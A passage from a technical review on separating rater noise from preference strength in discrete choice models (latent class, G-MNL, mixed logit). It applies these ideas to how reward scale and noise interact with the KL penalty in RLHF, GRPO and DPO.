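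There were also two noise classes. The noisier one contained 27% of people and had a noise scale 5.4 times that of the other. A museum with a large enough advantage to be chosen 88% of the time in the consistent class would be chosen only 59% of the time in the noisier class. An ordinary latent class model might have described many people in the noisier class as indifferent to price, tours and exhibitions. Younger people made less consistent choices, which Burke and colleagues had thought likely because they have less experience of museums.

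Karim, Craig and Poteet identified noise classes from how people responded in a study of demand for health insurance among single employees in the United States. They predicted noise class from variables that included the time a person took to complete the survey and the time of day, and they used socioeconomic characteristics to explain taste. After adjusting for noise, they still found four taste classes. Two were highly sensitive to the premium and a third to the quality of the cover. They called the fourth "stayers" because its members responded to neither. Stayers may not mind which plan they have, or they may have paid no attention.

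Karim and colleagues found in a Peruvian study that speed is an ambiguous sign of carelessness. They fitted a heteroskedastic logit to the choices of 983 adults, who each compared 34 pairs of health descriptions. When the descriptions covered only health problems, answers given in under 15 seconds were about 21% noisier than those that took 15 to 29 seconds. When the descriptions also included length of life, answers given in under 15 seconds were about 19% less noisy than those that took 30 to 59 seconds. Some fast answers may be careless, while others may come from easy choices.

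The SALC model of the same data had three taste classes and two noise classes. Adding the second noise class to a model with three taste classes lowered the BIC from 35,203 to 35,112. This was the largest model that converged, so more data might have supported more classes. The taste classes valued a year in the questionnaire's worst health state very differently, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is a year in full health. The class most concerned with quality of life valued it at −2.11, the middle class at −0.38, and the class most concerned with length of life at 0.36. About a quarter of respondents belong to this last class, which considers the state better than death, and a single set of values for Peru would hide their view.

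Membership of a taste class depended partly on the questionnaire. About 300 randomly selected respondents first did exercises in which they traded years of life for better health. They were more likely than other respondents to be in the quality-of-life class. Their odds of being in the middle class instead were about half as high, and their odds of being in the length-of-life class were about a third as high. Because the selection was random, the exercises probably changed how people answered.

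Karim and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that SALC fails to separate taste from scale, and say they addressed it by using different variables to predict taste class and noise class. But none of their predictors of noise class, including age, reported difficulty and interview length, was statistically significant. The separation therefore depends mainly on the model's assumption that noise classes differ by a common multiplier.

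### Classes that seem to contain only inattentive people

In the Dutch valuation study, Karim and colleagues fitted a model with two taste classes and two noise classes, using each person's answers to 49 tasks. People in one taste class, 71% of the total, had a 99.8% chance of preferring perfect health to the worst state, compared with 55% in the other. Members of the second class were more often young and male, and the researchers called it a "garbage class" whose answers could be disregarded.

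They acknowledged that these people might have been either indifferent or answering at random, two explanations that fit the choices equally well. The garbage class may have appeared among the taste classes only because the model had two noise classes. If some people were noisier than both classes allowed, the model could fit their choices only by putting them in a class with no preferences.

Setting the garbage class aside made little difference to the results. The correlation between the 20 estimated coefficients and those in the official Dutch value set was 0.69 in an ordinary logit and 0.73 in the SALC model, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. Across all 3,125 possible health states, the correlation was 0.93 in both models.

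Magidson's survey had a similar class. In the ordinary four-class model, the largest class had small coefficients for every principle. Setting them all to zero, as if its members had chosen at random, improved the BIC from 21,099.5 to 21,091.0 but lowered the log-likelihood by 33. A likelihood ratio test would give a statistic of 66, far above the threshold of 23.7, and would reject the hypothesis that these people had no preferences. The BIC favours random choice because it penalises the 14 extra coefficients more heavily than the test does.

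In the SALC model, 31% of people belonged to the least consistent noise class, whose noise scale was about seven times that of the most consistent one. Their answers contain little information about taste, although Magidson presents it as an advantage that the model can still assign them to the taste class that best matches those answers. Suppose someone prefers "value for money" to a principle with a coefficient of zero. With Magidson's estimates, this choice multiplies the odds that they belong to the taste class that favours value for money, rather than one that doesn't, by about 8 if they are in the most consistent noise class, but by only 1.4 if they are in the least consistent one.

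Researchers often look for inattention with a dominated option, one that is worse than another in every respect. About 19% of the Dutch respondents chose one, and they were more likely to belong to the noisier class. Genie, Reed and Ozdemir (2026), in *Guidance or Misdirection*, tested what such a choice means in a survey of 626 heart failure patients. The patients could choose no device or either of two implanted devices that carried risks and had no benefits. More than half (340) chose a device. The researchers warned a random half of this group that the device would not improve their daily activities but could kill them or cause complications, then let them choose again. Of those warned, 71% still chose a device.

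Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all of these choices. Some patients may prefer any treatment to none, or may not have believed that a device would have no benefit. For chatbot answers, opposite tastes are a further reason not to discard a class with coefficients near zero. Hardly anyone prefers the worst health to the best, but a class that combines raters who like long answers with raters who dislike them could appear indifferent to length.

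### The independence assumption

The likelihood above multiplies π_c by ρ_k, which assumes that noisy people make up the same proportion of every taste class. The assumption fails if, for example, specialists want different things from crowd workers and also judge more consistently. Karim and colleagues' Peruvian model relaxes it slightly by letting age and other characteristics predict both taste class and noise class. Taste and noise can then be related only through those characteristics.

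An analyst can drop the assumption that taste and noise classes are independent by giving each combination of the two its own share. With three taste classes and two noise classes, this adds two parameters, and a likelihood ratio test can show whether they improve the fit.

Without the assumption, the model may not be able to estimate how noisy a taste class is. If all the students in the earlier example belong to one noise class, they could have coefficients of 1, 0.5 and −1 and a noise scale of 1, or coefficients of 2, 1 and −2 and a noise scale of 2. Both sets of values give the same choice probabilities. If the students include both careful and noisy raters, their noise scales are easier to estimate, but only by assuming that careful students are exactly as careful as careful specialists.

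Hancock and Buckell (2025), in *A generalised discrete mixture model to better capture preference heterogeneity*, address a similar problem among tastes. An ordinary latent class model ties a person's tastes for different features together, so it might represent everyone who cares about cost as ignoring quality. A discrete mixture model treats the tastes as independent. Their generalised model adds parameters that make particular combinations of tastes more common, and so estimates how closely the tastes are linked. It fitted data from two studies of smoking preferences substantially better than latent class models did. A similar approach could link taste to noise, although the noise levels would still need to mean the same thing in every taste class.

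Genie and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence that taste and noise can interact. On average, the warning made patients' later choices 25% less consistent, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. They then fitted a latent class model that let the warning's effect on noise differ between taste classes, and found that consistency fell among patients who were sensitive to risk and rose among those who disliked devices. A model with one effect for all patients would have missed this difference. However, the rise may not be a change in noise, because patients who came to dislike devices more would also refuse them more consistently.

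## Random scale and the dispute over whether it can be separated, 2010 to 2026

Latent class models sort people into a few types, while a mixed logit gives each person their own coefficients, which the analyst treats as random draws from a population distribution. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues added a random multiplier on all of a person's coefficients in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, a 2007 working paper that a marketing journal published in 2010. They interpreted the multiplier as a difference in consistency. The model became popular almost immediately, but critics replied that no one can tell from choices whether the multiplier has anything to do with noise.

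### Mixed logit

Let θ_n stand for rater n's fitted coefficients, one for each feature of an answer. Each equals the rater's true coefficient divided by their noise scale, b_n/s_n. If the analyst knew θ_n, the probability of all the rater's choices would be a product of ordinary logit probabilities. Since the analyst doesn't, a mixed logit averages this product over the population:

L_n = ∫ [Π_t σ(θ·x_t)] f(θ) dθ.

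Here x_t is the difference in features between the answer the rater chose in comparison t and the one they rejected, θ·x_t is the fitted reward gap, and f is the distribution of coefficients. The integral has no simple formula, so a computer approximates it by drawing a few hundred sets of coefficients from f, calculating the product for each, and averaging the products. The analyst then looks for the f that makes the observed choices most probable.

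The analyst has to choose the general shape of f in advance. Most analysts use a normal distribution and estimate a mean and a variance for each coefficient. A full-covariance model also estimates the correlation between each pair of coefficients, such as whether raters who care more about accuracy also tend to care more about clarity. With ten features, the model has to estimate 55 variances and covariances.

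McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that mixed logits can approximate any model in which people pick the option with the highest reward plus error. The approximation requires the right f, the distribution of θ, and Fiebig and colleagues complain that many practitioners wrongly think the proof covers only normal distributions. A latent class model is a mixed logit in which θ can take only a few values. *MixDPO* (2026) applies mixed logits with continuous θ to DPO.

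Like latent class models, mixed logits need several choices from each person.

### One multiplier on every coefficient

From 1999 onwards, Jordan Louviere and others argued that much of the apparent variation in taste in choice studies was really variation in scale. The scaled logit takes this idea to its limit:

θ_n = λ_n b.

In this model, everyone has the same true coefficients, b, and people differ only in λ_n, a positive random number that represents 1/s_n. Fiebig and colleagues gave λ_n a lognormal distribution with a mean of 1, so the model needs just one more parameter than an ordinary logit, the standard deviation of log λ_n, called τ. In one of their data sets τ was 0.45, so someone at the 90th percentile had coefficients 57% above the average and someone at the 10th had coefficients 46% below it.

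In a scaled logit, everyone would give up the same amount of accuracy for a unit of clarity. The generalized multinomial logit (G-MNL) adds differences in taste:

θ_n = λ_n b + w η_n + (1 − w) λ_n η_n.

Now b is the average taste and η_n is rater n's normally distributed departure from it. The weight w, which Fiebig and colleagues call γ, lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much the multiplier also applies to the departures. If w = 0, the formula becomes λ_n(b + η_n), which is what differences in noise would produce, because noise divides every coefficient. If w = 1, the multiplier applies only to the average taste. Keane and Wasi (2016), in *How to Model Consumer Heterogeneity?*, acknowledge that this version doesn't fit the interpretation of λ_n as the importance of unobserved influences. Setting τ = 0 turns G-MNL into a normal mixed logit, and removing η_n turns it into a scaled logit.

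### The comparison on ten data sets

Fiebig and colleagues fitted these models to ten surveys. The last column of the table shows the scaled logit's gain in log-likelihood over an ordinary logit, as a share of G-MNL's gain.

| Topic | Choices per person | Model with the lowest BIC | Share of gain from the multiplier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests (two surveys) and cervical smears | 16 or 32 | G-MNL | 40–66% |
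| Pizza delivery (two) and holidays (two) | 16 or 32 | G-MNL | 13–23% |
| Mobile phones | 8 | Scaled logit | 71% |
| Charge cards (two) | 4 | Scaled logit | 21–22% |

A model with a multiplier therefore had the lowest BIC in all ten surveys. The Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters less, was lowest for G-MNL in eight surveys and for a mixed logit with correlated tastes in the two on charge cards, by a small margin.

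In the first survey, 210 Ashkenazi Jews chose whether to take tests for Tay-Sachs disease and cystic fibrosis. An ordinary logit with 11 parameters had a log-likelihood of −3,717. Adding the multiplier raised it to −3,223. A full-covariance mixed logit reached −2,500 with 77 parameters, and G-MNL reached −2,480 with 79.

Fiebig and colleagues also tested the criteria on 40 simulated data sets in which tastes were normally distributed and noise was constant. The BIC wrongly favoured G-MNL in 5 of them, and the Akaike criterion did so in 19. This supports using the BIC, but only if tastes are normally distributed. The test doesn't show how often the criteria would favour G-MNL if noise were constant and tastes had some other distribution.

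### Hess and Rose's objection

Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accepted that people may well differ in scale but rejected attempts to separate those differences from differences in taste. Choices depend on a person's scale, λ_n, and tastes, b_n, only through their product, θ_n, so any distribution of θ_n that an analyst finds could also come from a population in which noise is constant and only tastes vary.

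G-MNL can still fit better than a normal mixed logit, because the product of a lognormal variable and a normal one has a more flexible distribution than a normal variable alone. To remove this advantage, Hess and Rose used lognormal distributions throughout. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so the multiplier no longer makes the distribution more flexible. Their data came from 2,197 people in Denmark who chose between routes that differed in time and cost.

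| Tastes for time and cost | Noise | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Constant | 4 | −9,462.84 |
| Independent | Random multiplier | 5 | −9,326.45 |
| Correlated | Constant | 5 | −9,326.70 |
| Correlated | Random multiplier | 6 | −9,323.86 |

Adding a multiplier to the model in the first row improves the log-likelihood by 136. This isn't strong evidence that noise varies, because letting the tastes be correlated gives about the same improvement without any variation in noise. The second and third rows are the same model, and their log-likelihoods differ only because of simulation error.

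Multiplying both coefficients by λ_n adds log λ_n to both logarithms, which raises their covariance by τ². The covariance implied by the published estimates is about 3.4 in the second row and 3.3 in the third. It could come entirely from noise, entirely from taste, or from both. The model in the fourth row is meant to estimate both parts, but two variances and one covariance can't determine its four parameters.

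### Eight raters

A small simulation shows how noise creates correlation. Eight raters have true coefficients of 1 or 2 for accuracy and for clarity, in every combination, and half have twice the noise of the others.

| Rater | Noise scale | True accuracy, clarity | Fitted accuracy, clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
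| 5 | 2 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1, 2 | 0.5, 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The true coefficients are uncorrelated, but the fitted ones have a correlation of 0.47, because noise shrinks both of a rater's coefficients by the same factor. Even with unlimited choices from every rater, an analyst could learn only the last column. That column would be the same if all eight raters had a noise scale of 1 and those who cared more about accuracy also tended to care more about clarity. Raters 1 and 8 make identical choices, although in the simulation rater 8 cares twice as much as rater 1 and is twice as noisy.

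Hess and Train generalised this point in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*. In one of their examples, buyers' coefficients for rebates and cheap loans on efficient appliances have a correlation of 0.3. Some buyers may respond strongly to any financial offer, which would raise the correlation, while others may dislike borrowing and prefer rebates, which would lower it. Differences in noise between buyers would also raise it. Only the total correlation can be estimated from choice data, not how much each source contributes. For the same reason, a correlation of zero wouldn't show that noise is constant.

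With ten features, a full-covariance mixed logit has 45 correlations. G-MNL, in its usual form with independent tastes, has only τ to represent them all, so τ reflects correlation from any source. The full-covariance mixed logit already includes the pattern that noise would create, if the two models give each coefficient the same shape of distribution. If a test doesn't reject G-MNL's restrictions, a researcher can conclude at most that the correlations look as they would if noise were their only source. Even then, the sample may have been too small to reveal other sources.

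Hess and Train make a similar criticism of SALC. A model with three taste classes and two noise classes amounts to one with six ordinary classes and restrictions on their coefficients, so it may fit better than an ordinary three-class model simply because it is more flexible.

They also object to the common shortcut of not applying the multiplier to constants. Many choice models include constants for a person's liking for an option apart from its listed features, such as a habit of picking the answer on the left. Fiebig and colleagues left the constants unscaled in the six surveys that had them, partly because the estimates tended to take extreme values otherwise. But more noise would shrink a person's constants along with the other coefficients, so a multiplier that leaves them out doesn't represent noise.

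Hess and Train advise researchers who want to allow for every source of correlation to estimate a full-covariance mixed logit, and note that standard software can handle hundreds of parameters. They accept simpler models as long as researchers don't call the multiplier's spread a measure of noise. Hess and Rose suggest relating scale to observed features, as the heteroskedastic logit does, or adding another kind of measurement, but warn that either approach may pick up something other than noise.

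### The case for the multiplier

Fiebig and colleagues had a behavioural reason for their interpretation. In the larger pizza survey, 328 people made 32 choices between delivery services with 16 features. G-MNL improved on the mixed logit mainly for the people whose choices the mixed logit had predicted best and worst. The best-predicted third included 22 people who always chose fresher ingredients and 18 who always chose the lower price. The worst-predicted third hardly responded to the features, and assuming a 50% chance for every choice generally predicted their choices better than the mixed logit did.

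Under a normal mixed logit, someone can ignore all 16 features only if 16 separate draws fall near zero, whereas one small λ_n is enough under G-MNL. High correlation between the mixed logit's coefficients doesn't generally solve this because, as Keane and Wasi point out, they would all approach zero together only if their standard deviations were proportional to their means.

This is good evidence against the normal distribution, but weaker evidence about noise. A person whose coefficients are all near zero may have chosen carelessly or not cared which pizza came. Keane and Wasi later fitted the same survey with a mixture of normals, which assumes a few types of people, each with its own normal distribution of tastes. This model has no common multiplier, yet it fitted substantially better than G-MNL. G-MNL did better in the smaller pizza survey. *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity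 in Consumer Choice Behavior* (Keane and Wasi, 2013) found that no model was always best across all ten surveys, but that several alternatives, including G-MNL and the mixture of normals, typically beat the normal mixed logit.

A second argument, which Fiebig and colleagues offered as a preliminary hypothesis, is that people differ more in consistency when the options are hard to evaluate. They had found that the multiplier alone accounted for a larger share of the improvement in the surveys on phones and medical tests than in those on pizza, holidays and charge cards. However, their attempts to explain scale by the complexity of the task or by people's characteristics had little success.

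The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than their conclusions suggest. In a footnote, Fiebig and colleagues call it a misconception that random-coefficient and scale models differ fundamentally, since both only specify how coefficients vary. Keane and Wasi accept that some readers may prefer to treat G-MNL as another distribution for the coefficients, without the behavioural interpretation.

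The multiplier's practical advantage is that it adds few parameters. The scaled logit had the lowest BIC in exactly the three surveys with the fewest choices per person. In the mobile phone survey, a version that also let the constant vary across people needed 17 parameters, compared with 45 for the mixed logit, and its BIC was 176 points lower. Preference datasets in which each rater judges only a handful of pairs may likewise have enough data to estimate one multiplier but not dozens of correlations. That would be a reason to use the multiplier for prediction, whatever causes it to vary.

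### Willingness to pay

The noise scale cancels in a ratio of two coefficients, as in the Swait-Louviere example. When the denominator is the coefficient on cost, economists call the ratio willingness to pay. In the Danish data, an ordinary logit gives coefficients of −0.0365 for a minute of travel and −0.0578 for a krone. Their ratio is 0.63 kroner per minute, or about 38 kroner per hour.

A ratio can still be wrong if the model of taste is wrong, even though scale cancels out of it. When Hess and Rose fitted a scaled logit to the same data, the estimated value of an hour fell to under 9 kroner. That model assumes everyone has the same ratio, but the Danish travellers differed in how they traded time against money.

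In a mixed logit, the ratio varies from person to person, and its distribution can behave badly. If the cost coefficient is normal, some of its values lie close to zero, and dividing by them makes the average willingness to pay undefined. Many researchers therefore estimate the model in "willingness-to-pay space", where the fitted reward gap is

k_n × (difference in cost + v_n × difference in time).

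Here k_n is the cost coefficient and v_n is the person's value of time. The analyst can then choose a sensible distribution for v_n directly.

With fixed coefficients, a model in willingness-to-pay space has the same likelihood, valuations and standard errors as its counterpart in preference space. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) makes this point in response to the belief that they are different models and that one might fit better. The two versions are also equivalent for latent class models, unless a class ignores cost, and for models with lognormal coefficients and full covariance. Among the studies Hess cites, four found a better fit in preference space and four in willingness-to-pay space. Such differences come from the distributions researchers chose for each version.

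Assuming independence is one such choice, and it has opposite effects in the two versions. If the time and cost coefficients are independent, people who mind cost more will tend to have a lower value of time. If the value of time is independent of the cost coefficient, people who mind cost more will also tend to mind time more, just as they would if noise varied. Hess therefore warns against calling k_n a scale parameter, since it may vary because of noise or because some people care more about money.

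Another example in the paper shows how little a ratio such as the value of time reveals about preference strength. In two models, the value of time rises with income in exactly the same way, in one because richer people mind cost less and in the other because they mind time more. The models predict different choices if everyone has the same noise scale. If noise can also vary with income, they can predict the same choices, so choice data can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

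### Predicted choices

Choice probabilities depend only on the distribution of θ_n, so they don't change when an analyst reinterprets noise as taste. They can also be checked against new choices. In the larger pizza survey, the mixed logit and G-MNL both predicted that about 39% of people would choose a gourmet pizza that cost $4 more, but their predictions for individuals differed. When one service offered fresh ingredients for an extra $4, G-MNL predicted that 8% of people would be almost certain to choose it and 5% almost certain to refuse it, while the mixed logit predicted hardly anyone at either extreme. In the survey, 7% always chose the fresh ingredients and 8% always chose the lower price.

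According to the estimated ratios, only 20% to 23% of people valued the gourmet pizza at more than the extra $4, but 39% were predicted to choose it. The two figures can differ because someone who would pay only $3 extra may still choose the gourmet pizza in nearly half of their decisions if their coefficients are small. Fiebig and colleagues conclude that researchers should rely less on willingness to pay and more on simulated demand.

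## Reward scale and the KL penalty, 2017 to 2026

An econometrician who only wants to predict choices can leave noise and preference strength combined, because the fitted rewards already give the right probabilities. RLHF also weighs the fitted rewards against a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, and that penalty has its own unit. Anything that changes the size of the rewards, including rater noise, therefore changes how far the policy moves.

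### How early systems set the scale

Before researchers applied the method to chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and fitted a reward model to their choices. Because people sometimes slip however large the reward gap is, the team assumed that every rater answers at random 10% of the time, and did not estimate a separate rate for each. The predicted share of choices for the better clip is then 0.05 + 0.9 × σ(fitted gap), which never exceeds 95%. A 75% share implies a fitted gap of 1.25, compared with 1.1 without the assumption, and a 90% share implies 2.8, compared with 2.2. The assumption therefore stretches large gaps more than small ones.

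Christiano and colleagues also normalized the rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, noting that the comparisons don't determine where the rewards are centered. They used several reward models and normalized each one's scores before averaging them, which kept a model with large scores from dominating.

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Their loss function had no term for raters answering at random. They rescaled the reward model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's answers, to keep the scale consistent during training. In some experiments they retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, so a drifting scale would have changed the relative strength of the KL penalty partway through.

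If all raters have the same noise scale s, dividing the fitted rewards by their standard deviation removes it. The fitted rewards are the true reward r divided by s, and their standard deviation is that of r divided by s, so s cancels. The rescaled rewards are in units of the true reward's standard deviation across the reference model's answers. With limited data, however, part of the spread in the fitted rewards is estimation error. If a reward model has learned little from very noisy raters, dividing by a small standard deviation will magnify its mistakes.

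The next two influential systems, both from OpenAI, fixed only the zero point of the reward scale. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, did the same with answers that raters had written, and explained that shifting all the scores doesn't affect the reward model's loss. Such a shift doesn't affect the best policy either. Neither paper describes dividing the scores by anything. Stiennon and colleagues trained their model to predict the log odds that a rater prefers a summary and used those log odds directly as the reward, so the raters' noise set the unit of reward.

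Under this convention, the raters' consistency affects the strength of the KL penalty. The raters who trained InstructGPT's reward model agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, hired as a check, agreed 77.3% of the time. If everyone had the same tastes and every pair of responses had the same fitted score gap, these rates would imply gaps of about 1.6 and 1.9. A reward model trained on the second group's choices would then give scores 16% larger, which has the same effect on the best policy as lowering β by 14%.

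*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports that the reward model's scores for ChatGLM, a Chinese chatbot, fluctuated widely during training, so the developers added a penalty that pulls scores towards zero. Smaller scores have the same effect on the policy as noisier raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that raw scores have an arbitrary scale as well as an arbitrary zero, but the centring it recommends fixes only the zero.

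The guide also gives a loss function that does set a unit, max(0, m − gap), where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's and m is a margin the developer chooses. If raters judge one pair many times, the gap that minimizes this loss is exactly m, whether they choose the better answer 55% or 90% of the time. The gap therefore doesn't depend on the noise scale, but it also contains no information about preference strength.

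### Noise as a stronger KL penalty

Take one prompt, meaning a question or instruction to the model. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of giving answer y, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's. With fitted rewards r(y)/s, RLHF maximizes

Σ_y π(y) × [r(y)/s − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

The best policy has the form introduced earlier,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/(β·s)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y)/s = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the first formula turns it into

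β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues gave this solution for a known reward, without a noise scale. When the reward comes from choices, the best policy depends on s only through the effective KL coefficient, β·s, so doubling the raters' noise has the same effect as doubling β.

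Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, the true reward gap is 1 in favour of A, and β is 0.5. If s = 1, the best policy gives A with probability σ(1/0.5), or 88%. If s = 2, the probability falls to σ(1/(0.5 × 2)), or 73%, although the raters value the answers as before. The policy also stays closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 0.11 nats instead of 0.33. Halving β to 0.25 brings the probability back to 88%.

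A developer can't tell from the choices whether to halve β, because the fitted gap would also have halved if the raters had cared half as much. In that case, 73% would be right for a developer who wants to trade true reward against KL divergence at a constant rate, and halving β would move the policy too far from the reference policy.

Each choice carries less information when raters are noisy, but s is a poor measure of the resulting uncertainty and so a poor basis for making the policy more cautious. If raters prefer A in 73% of 100 comparisons, the standard error of the fitted gap is about 0.23. With the same preference rate over 10,000 comparisons, it falls to about 0.02. The gap itself stays the same size, so the policy responds to it in the same way even though the estimate is far more certain. Developers often combine a KL penalty with reward-model ensembles, which are meant to measure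 the uncertainty directly.

Developers often try several values of β and keep the one that gives the best answers. This compensates for the overall noise scale, so they don't have to estimate it. Problems are more likely when a developer copies β from another project, replaces crowd workers with specialists, or adds a new batch of comparisons from less consistent raters.

### Procedures that cancel the noise scale

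Tuning one β can't correct for noise that differs between prompts. Suppose a second prompt also has a true gap of 1 and a 50/50 reference, but it asks for a technical explanation that raters find hard to judge, so s is 2 instead of 1. With β = 0.5, the policy gives the better answer 88% of the time on the easy prompt and 73% on the hard one. Halving β raises the rate on the hard prompt to 88%, but it also raises the rate on the easy one to 98%.

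The table shows which common procedures cancel each kind of noise at the best policy.

| Procedure | Noise common to all prompts | Noise that differs between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw or centred scores, fixed β | Remains | Remains |
| Scores divided by their overall standard deviation, fixed β | Cancels | Remains |
| Fixed KL budget | Cancels | Remains |
| KL penalty subtracted from scores, then both normalized over a batch | Remains | Remains |
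| Scores normalized over a batch, separate KL penalty | Cancels | Remains |
| Scores divided by each prompt's standard deviation, separate KL penalty | Cancels | Cancels |
| Best-of-n selection | Cancels | Cancels |

With a fixed KL budget, the developer chooses how far the policy may move from the reference model and looks for the highest reward within that distance. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which policy scores highest. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of this method in some experiments, with targets of 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 nats for cheerful ones. They did so to make models easier to compare, not because of anything to do with raters, since models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended up at very different distances from the reference model.

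Their method adjusts β after each step, raising it if the KL divergence is above the target and lowering it if the divergence is below. The percentage change in β is a tenth of the percentage error in the divergence, up to a maximum of 2%. In the example with A and B, a target of 0.33 nats would lead to β = 0.5 for the careful raters and β = 0.25 for the noisy ones, and the policy would give A 88% of the time in both cases. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 would take at least 35 steps.

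The budget applies to the average over all prompts, so individual prompts can use different amounts of it. If the easy and hard prompts share an average budget of 0.33 nats, the best policy gives the better answer 94% of the time on the easy prompt and 80% on the hard one. The easy prompt uses about 70% of the total budget only because raters judge it more consistently.

Best-of-n selection does equalize them, because it uses only the order of the scores. If the reference model gives A half the time and writes three answers, at least one is A in 87.5% of cases, and a reward model that ranks A above B will then select it. The KL divergence from the reference model doesn't depend on the size of the scores either. If ties are rare, the selected answer's rank among all possible answers, as a fraction u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹),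 which is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16.

However, best-of-n also ignores true preference strength. It selects response A over response B just as often when A is slightly better as when B would endanger the user. Noise can still do harm because a reward model trained on a limited number of noisy choices will rank more pairs in the wrong order.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method from 2024, normalizes reward scores within each prompt. The policy writes several answers to the prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are A and two are B, the normalized scores are +1 and −1 whether the reward model scores A above B by 1 or by 0.01. Multiplying all of a prompt's scores by the same positive number therefore doesn't change the reward term.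 GRPO applies the KL penalty separately, so the penalty has the same weight relative to the normalized scores on every prompt. Normalization removes differences in scale between prompts, whether they come from rater noise or from how much the choice of answer matters.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, criticize GRPO for other reasons. When all the answers in a group have similar scores, the standard deviation is close to zero and the normalized scores can become very large. They also prove that the normalization biases the estimate of each answer's advantage, because the same few scores determine both the numerator and the denominator. They propose normalizing over a whole batch of prompts, typically a thousand or more.

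Hu and colleagues give two versions of this idea that treat noise differently, although they don't discuss the difference. In the version for general chatbot training, the policy generates one answer to each prompt, and the method subtracts the KL penalty from the score before dividing by the batch's standard deviation. This scales the score and the penalty by the same factor, so the balance between them still depends on β·s. In the version for complex reasoning, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the method normalizes the scores first and applies the KL penalty separately. The overall noise scale then cancels, but differences in noise between prompts remain because all prompts share one standard deviation.

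Hu and colleagues compared the single-answer version with GRPO, using a reward model trained on about 700,000 human preferences. The two scored 46.7 and 46.8 on a chatbot benchmark. GRPO's reward and KL divergence rose faster during training, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a sign that GRPO was exploiting the reward model's mistakes. But the methods place the KL penalty differently, so the same nominal β would not constrain both policies equally, and the faster rise could partly reflect a weaker effective penalty.

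### The coefficient in DPO

DPO has no reward scores for a developer to rescale. Its coefficient β multiplies the margin Δ, which is the log-ratio of policy to reference model for the preferred answer minus the same log-ratio for the rejected one. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) repeats the DPO derivation with an explicit noise scale.

Let λ be the weight on the KL penalty in units of the true reward. The best policy then satisfies r_A − r_B = λΔ. Raters with noise scale s choose A with probability σ((r_A − r_B)/s), and substituting the first equation into this gives

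P(A over B) = σ((λ/s) × Δ).

DPO's coefficient is therefore β = λ/s. As Kruzhilov points out, the choices identify only this ratio, not λ and s separately.

This agrees with the RLHF result, although one formula multiplies by s and the other divides by it. Rearranging β = λ/s gives λ = β·s, the effective KL coefficient. A developer who keeps β at 0.5 while the raters' noise doubles effectively doubles λ. In the example with A and B, DPO fits σ(0.5 × Δ) to a choice rate of σ(1/s), so the margin Δ is 2 when s = 1 and 1 when s = 2. With a 50/50 reference, these margins give the same 88% and 73%.

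The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any probabilities the true reward implies. A language model may not be able to, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) construct an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy starts with equal probabilities and has a single parameter, θ. It gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely.

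If nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, DPO raises θ to match the first answer's lead. With β = 5, for example, the probability of the best answer, the second, falls from 33% to 27%. The average reward falls from 2 to 1.94, even with unlimited data from raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. RLHF with a separate reward model would lower θ instead. In such cases, no value of β makes DPO equivalent to RLHF, whether or not the developer knows the noise scale.

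### When a smaller coefficient moves the policy less

The derivation also describes only the end point of training, and real training may stop well before it. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences, using 14 values of β and a fixed learning rate. The optimizer was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each parameter in proportion to the gradient of the loss. The table shows some of the results on held-out data.

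| β | KL divergence per token (nats) | Average margin Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.003 | 0.99 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

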